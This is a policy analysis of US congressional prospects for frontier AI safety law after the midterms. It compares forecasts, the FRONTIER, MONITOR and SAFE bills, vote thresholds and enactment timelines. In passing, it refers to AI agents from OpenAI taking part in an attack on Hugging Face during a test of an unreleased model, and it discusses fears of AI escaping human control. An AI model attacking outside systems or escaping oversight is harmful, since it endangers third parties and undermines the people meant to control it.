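### Hashim's early law

Hashim's forecast is bolder and will be easier to check. He suspects that a bill with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models will pass Congress "in the first few months of next year". He considers the president's signature more likely than before the election but still uncertain, so his forecast could prove correct without the bill becoming law.

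He expects Republicans to defy Trump more readily after such a defeat and AI companies to soften their opposition. There is some evidence of softening at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft bill the company was circulating in October. Under it, the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The draft would also have overridden certain state laws.

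On 30 November Amodei published a stricter outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it included evaluators inside companies, safety thresholds and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. But Anthropic had long been friendlier to regulation than its competitors, so its shift is weak evidence of how the others will lobby.

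### The lawyers' case for gridlock

Law firms advising AI companies expect many hearings and fewer laws. National Law Review cites the president's veto, the Senate filibuster, divisions among Democrats and the approaching 2028 election. The table shows why the veto is a concern, assuming that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
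| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 31 |

Hashim and the lawyers disagree more about the veto than about the filibuster. Getting the four Republican senators needed to end a filibuster is realistic, since Hawley and John Kennedy of Louisiana have already pressed for action on AI. Overriding a veto would take eleven, which is much harder, so a bill would depend on whether Trump would sign it. National Law Review concedes that a poor Republican result could make him reconsider.

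Wiblin, who supports strict rules and hopes Congress will slow AI development, shares the lawyers' doubts. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he says an override would be "pretty hard to achieve" at the present level of concern, and guesses that it would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. His doubts carry some weight because they run against what he wants. He still thinks measures that both parties like are possible, such as protecting models from theft, tightening chip exports to China and shielding whistleblowers.

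The Democrats are also far from agreeing on one bill. Their proposals include:

- Enforceable standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with independent audits before release, from Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.
- A federal charter for every AI company, from Pramila Jayapal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress itself to approve its right to operate.
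- Legal liability for developers whose systems do things that would be unlawful for a person, from Lori Trahan.
- A ban on releasing superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists, from Greg Casar and the independent senator Bernie Sanders.

Standards and liability could go into the same law, but a ban is harder to combine with licensing, because licensing makes sense only if some of the systems will be safe enough to release.

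Committee chairs have reasons to resist a joint effort on AI. In October Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but incoming chairs have lobbied to keep the subject in their own committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee on AI and challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership. Schumer won on 1 December and has not taken a position on the committee. Bills with overlapping aims are already before different committees. House Homeland Security has a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, while Energy and Commerce and Intelligence have one on government reviews before release.

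### Three bills compared

By early December, three proposals had become the main candidates for a frontier AI law. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. (A different proposal from Senator Mark Warner has the same name.)

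Hashim and colleagues compared the three on 4 December. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can stop a release | The government, if a model is dangerous | The government, whose approval each advanced model needs | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
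| Stricter state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Start date | July version: three sets of rules due in 180 days | Hashim and colleagues give none | Emergency powers almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

The bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, a company would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Under the other two, it could release the model unless an official intervened, although SAFE would also require the company to meet federal safety standards first. American drug law moved from the second approach to the first in 1962, when Congress ended automatic approval.

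Independent testing organisations can hire quickly and pay well, but the House Democrat Josh Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The government's own testing centre is short of money and has no permanent head. SAFE would rely most heavily on this centre, even though it would need more rebuilding than the alternatives.

SAFE also most directly addresses the fear that AI could escape human control. The regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced development altogether,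 which Hashim and colleagues overlook when they call SAFE the first bill to tackle the pace of development directly. The Sanders and Casar bill has much less chance of passing than SAFE.

Hashim and colleagues also call SAFE the only bipartisan bill, but this is true only among these three. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler that would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model before its release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

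Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people. The attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

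### The price of Republican votes

In June 2026, Republicans and Democrats could agree on a frontier AI bill because each side got something. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a discussion draft that required large developers to provide safety plans and incident reports, and blocked state laws on model development for three years. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which kept a form of preemption by barring states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

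The revision that Trahan described on 19 November would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on by early December, although the two were still talking. Trahan has made the bill more attractive to Democrats by giving up what seems to have been much of its appeal to Obernolte.

The same bargain could cause trouble in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft under negotiation in September would have created a duty of care for AI companies and overridden state laws. John Thune, the Republican leader, had helped write it. Cantwell opposes broad preemption, and WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), considers it unlikely to pass.

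In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy praises the SAFE outline for leaving room "for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Some Republicans care more about state powers than about giving AI companies uniform rules. If four Republican senators agree with her, Democrats could get past a filibuster without offering to preempt state AI laws, though they would still probably need to offer more to reach 67 votes.

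### How long federal AI provisions take

Hashim's forecast allows a few months for a bill to pass, and Leicht's allows most of a year. Both could be checked against how long earlier AI provisions took to get from proposal to enactment. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal AI documents active between January 2020 and January 2026. But it combines proposals with enacted measures to show which risks the documents covered, so its results don't give a typical time from proposal to enactment.

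The paper found that the documents rarely discussed risks from interactions between AI systems, and seldom in detail. Hundreds of agents working together later attacked Hugging Face. Congress has fewer earlier drafts to borrow from on these risks than on ordinary computer security.

Two laws give a rough idea of how quickly Congress can legislate on AI. A bill for a national AI initiative, mostly about coordinating research, was introduced in the House in March 2020 and became law almost ten months later, on 1 January 2021, as part of the annual defence bill. Trump had vetoed the defence bill for other reasons, and Congress overrode his veto. The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Senators first introduced it in June 2024, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. They reintroduced it in January 2025,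 and Trump signed it that May, eleven months after the first version was introduced and four months after the second.

If each bill became law eleven months after it first appeared, the FRONTIER Act would become law in June 2027, SAFE in October and MONITOR in November. All three dates fall within or close to Leicht's window. At the four-month pace, a bill introduced in January would be ready in May, only slightly later than Hashim expects.

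Both precedents, however, make Congress look faster than it usually is. Most AI bills lapse, but these two became law. The research initiative imposed almost nothing on companies, and the Take It Down Act, which the president's wife campaigned for, passed the House by 409 votes to 2. They show that a year is long enough to pass a law when hardly anyone objects, but a licensing system for the country's most valuable companies would have determined opponents.

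### Eighteen months after the signature

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, so its main provisions would not apply until after the 2028 presidential election unless Congress passes it very quickly.

| Trump signs on | Most of SAFE starts on | Where that falls |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 30 September 2028 | Five weeks before the election |
| 30 June 2027 | 30 December 2028 | After the election, three weeks before the inauguration |
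| 31 October 2027 | 30 April 2029 | Under the next president |

SAFE would have to become law by early May 2027 for its main provisions to take effect before the presidential election on 7 November 2028. If it became law after 20 July 2027, they would take effect during the next president's term. Leicht's window runs well beyond both dates, so Congress could pass SAFE within it and still leave enforcement to the next administration.

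A new president could not repeal a statute alone, but a reluctant commerce secretary could write weak standards or rarely use the power to block. The new Congress in January 2029 could also postpone the start date again. The companies would know this and might put off preparing until after the election.

The delay is defensible because the regulator would need to hire evaluators, write standards and give companies time to comply. Shorter deadlines also don't guarantee speed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a 180-day deadline for three sets of rules in the July version of the bill. If the law were signed in June 2027, those rules would be due by late December. Biden's Commerce Department never finished its rule on foreign customers of cloud companies, despite a presidential order.

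The timing is worst for SAFE's limits on automated AI research. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate their research as soon as 2027. If he is right, the power to prevent this could arrive a year or more too late. The emergency power might help in the meantime, because the commerce secretary could use it to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. But it is designed for serious and immediate danger, and would be an odd way to limit the pace of research.

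In the meantime, that emergency power would belong to Trump's Commerce Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia investments linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chips, and they would be giving him a new power over AI companies during that investigation. Jacobs and her colleagues promise due process in their outline, which may reassure some members, but distrust of the administration is another reason a Democratic majority might hesitate to pass a strong bill.

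### Signs to look for in 2027

Hearings will do little to show which forecast is right, because everyone expects them. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Early hearings may not address the risk of losing control of AI. The first big ones after the midterms were about Nvidia, its chief executive and chip sales to China.

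Members take more political risk at later steps, so those steps reveal more about how concerned they are. A markup, in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, requires the chair to choose one text over competing versions. A Republican who co-sponsors a strict bill risks the president's disapproval. The dates and numbers below are rough judgements about what each forecast implies.

| Sign | Early passage (Hashim) | A deal later in 2027 (Leicht) | Gridlock (National Law Review) |
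|---|---|---|---|
| Committee assignments | One panel clearly leads by February | Leaders settle the dispute by early summer | Several panels keep competing bills |
| Markups | A frontier bill by March | A frontier bill between spring and autumn | Only narrower bills, such as children's safety |
| Republican co-sponsors | Four or more senators on a strict bill at the start | They join after concessions | They stay with chip controls and similar measures |
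| Vehicle | A bill of its own | A package with child safety, jobs or security | Small provisions in defence or spending bills |

Republican co-sponsors would be the earliest and most important sign of whether a strict law is possible. If no Republican senator has joined one of the three bills by April, Hashim's timetable will be in serious trouble, whatever the Democrats say in hearings. A number closer to eleven would suggest that Congress could act without Trump. The accord that AI companies signed in September and the Super Intelligence Force's report, due around the start of February, both give hesitant Republicans a reason to wait.

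Must-pass bills are harder to interpret. They are the most likely way around a veto, because rejecting one can shut down the government or delay defence policy. But party leaders negotiate them late and in private, and can drop an AI provision without a vote. Congress usually finishes the annual defence bill in December, after Leicht's window is supposed to have closed. If strict frontier rules became law in the defence bill of December 2027, he would have been right that a package deal was needed but wrong about when the primaries would prevent one.
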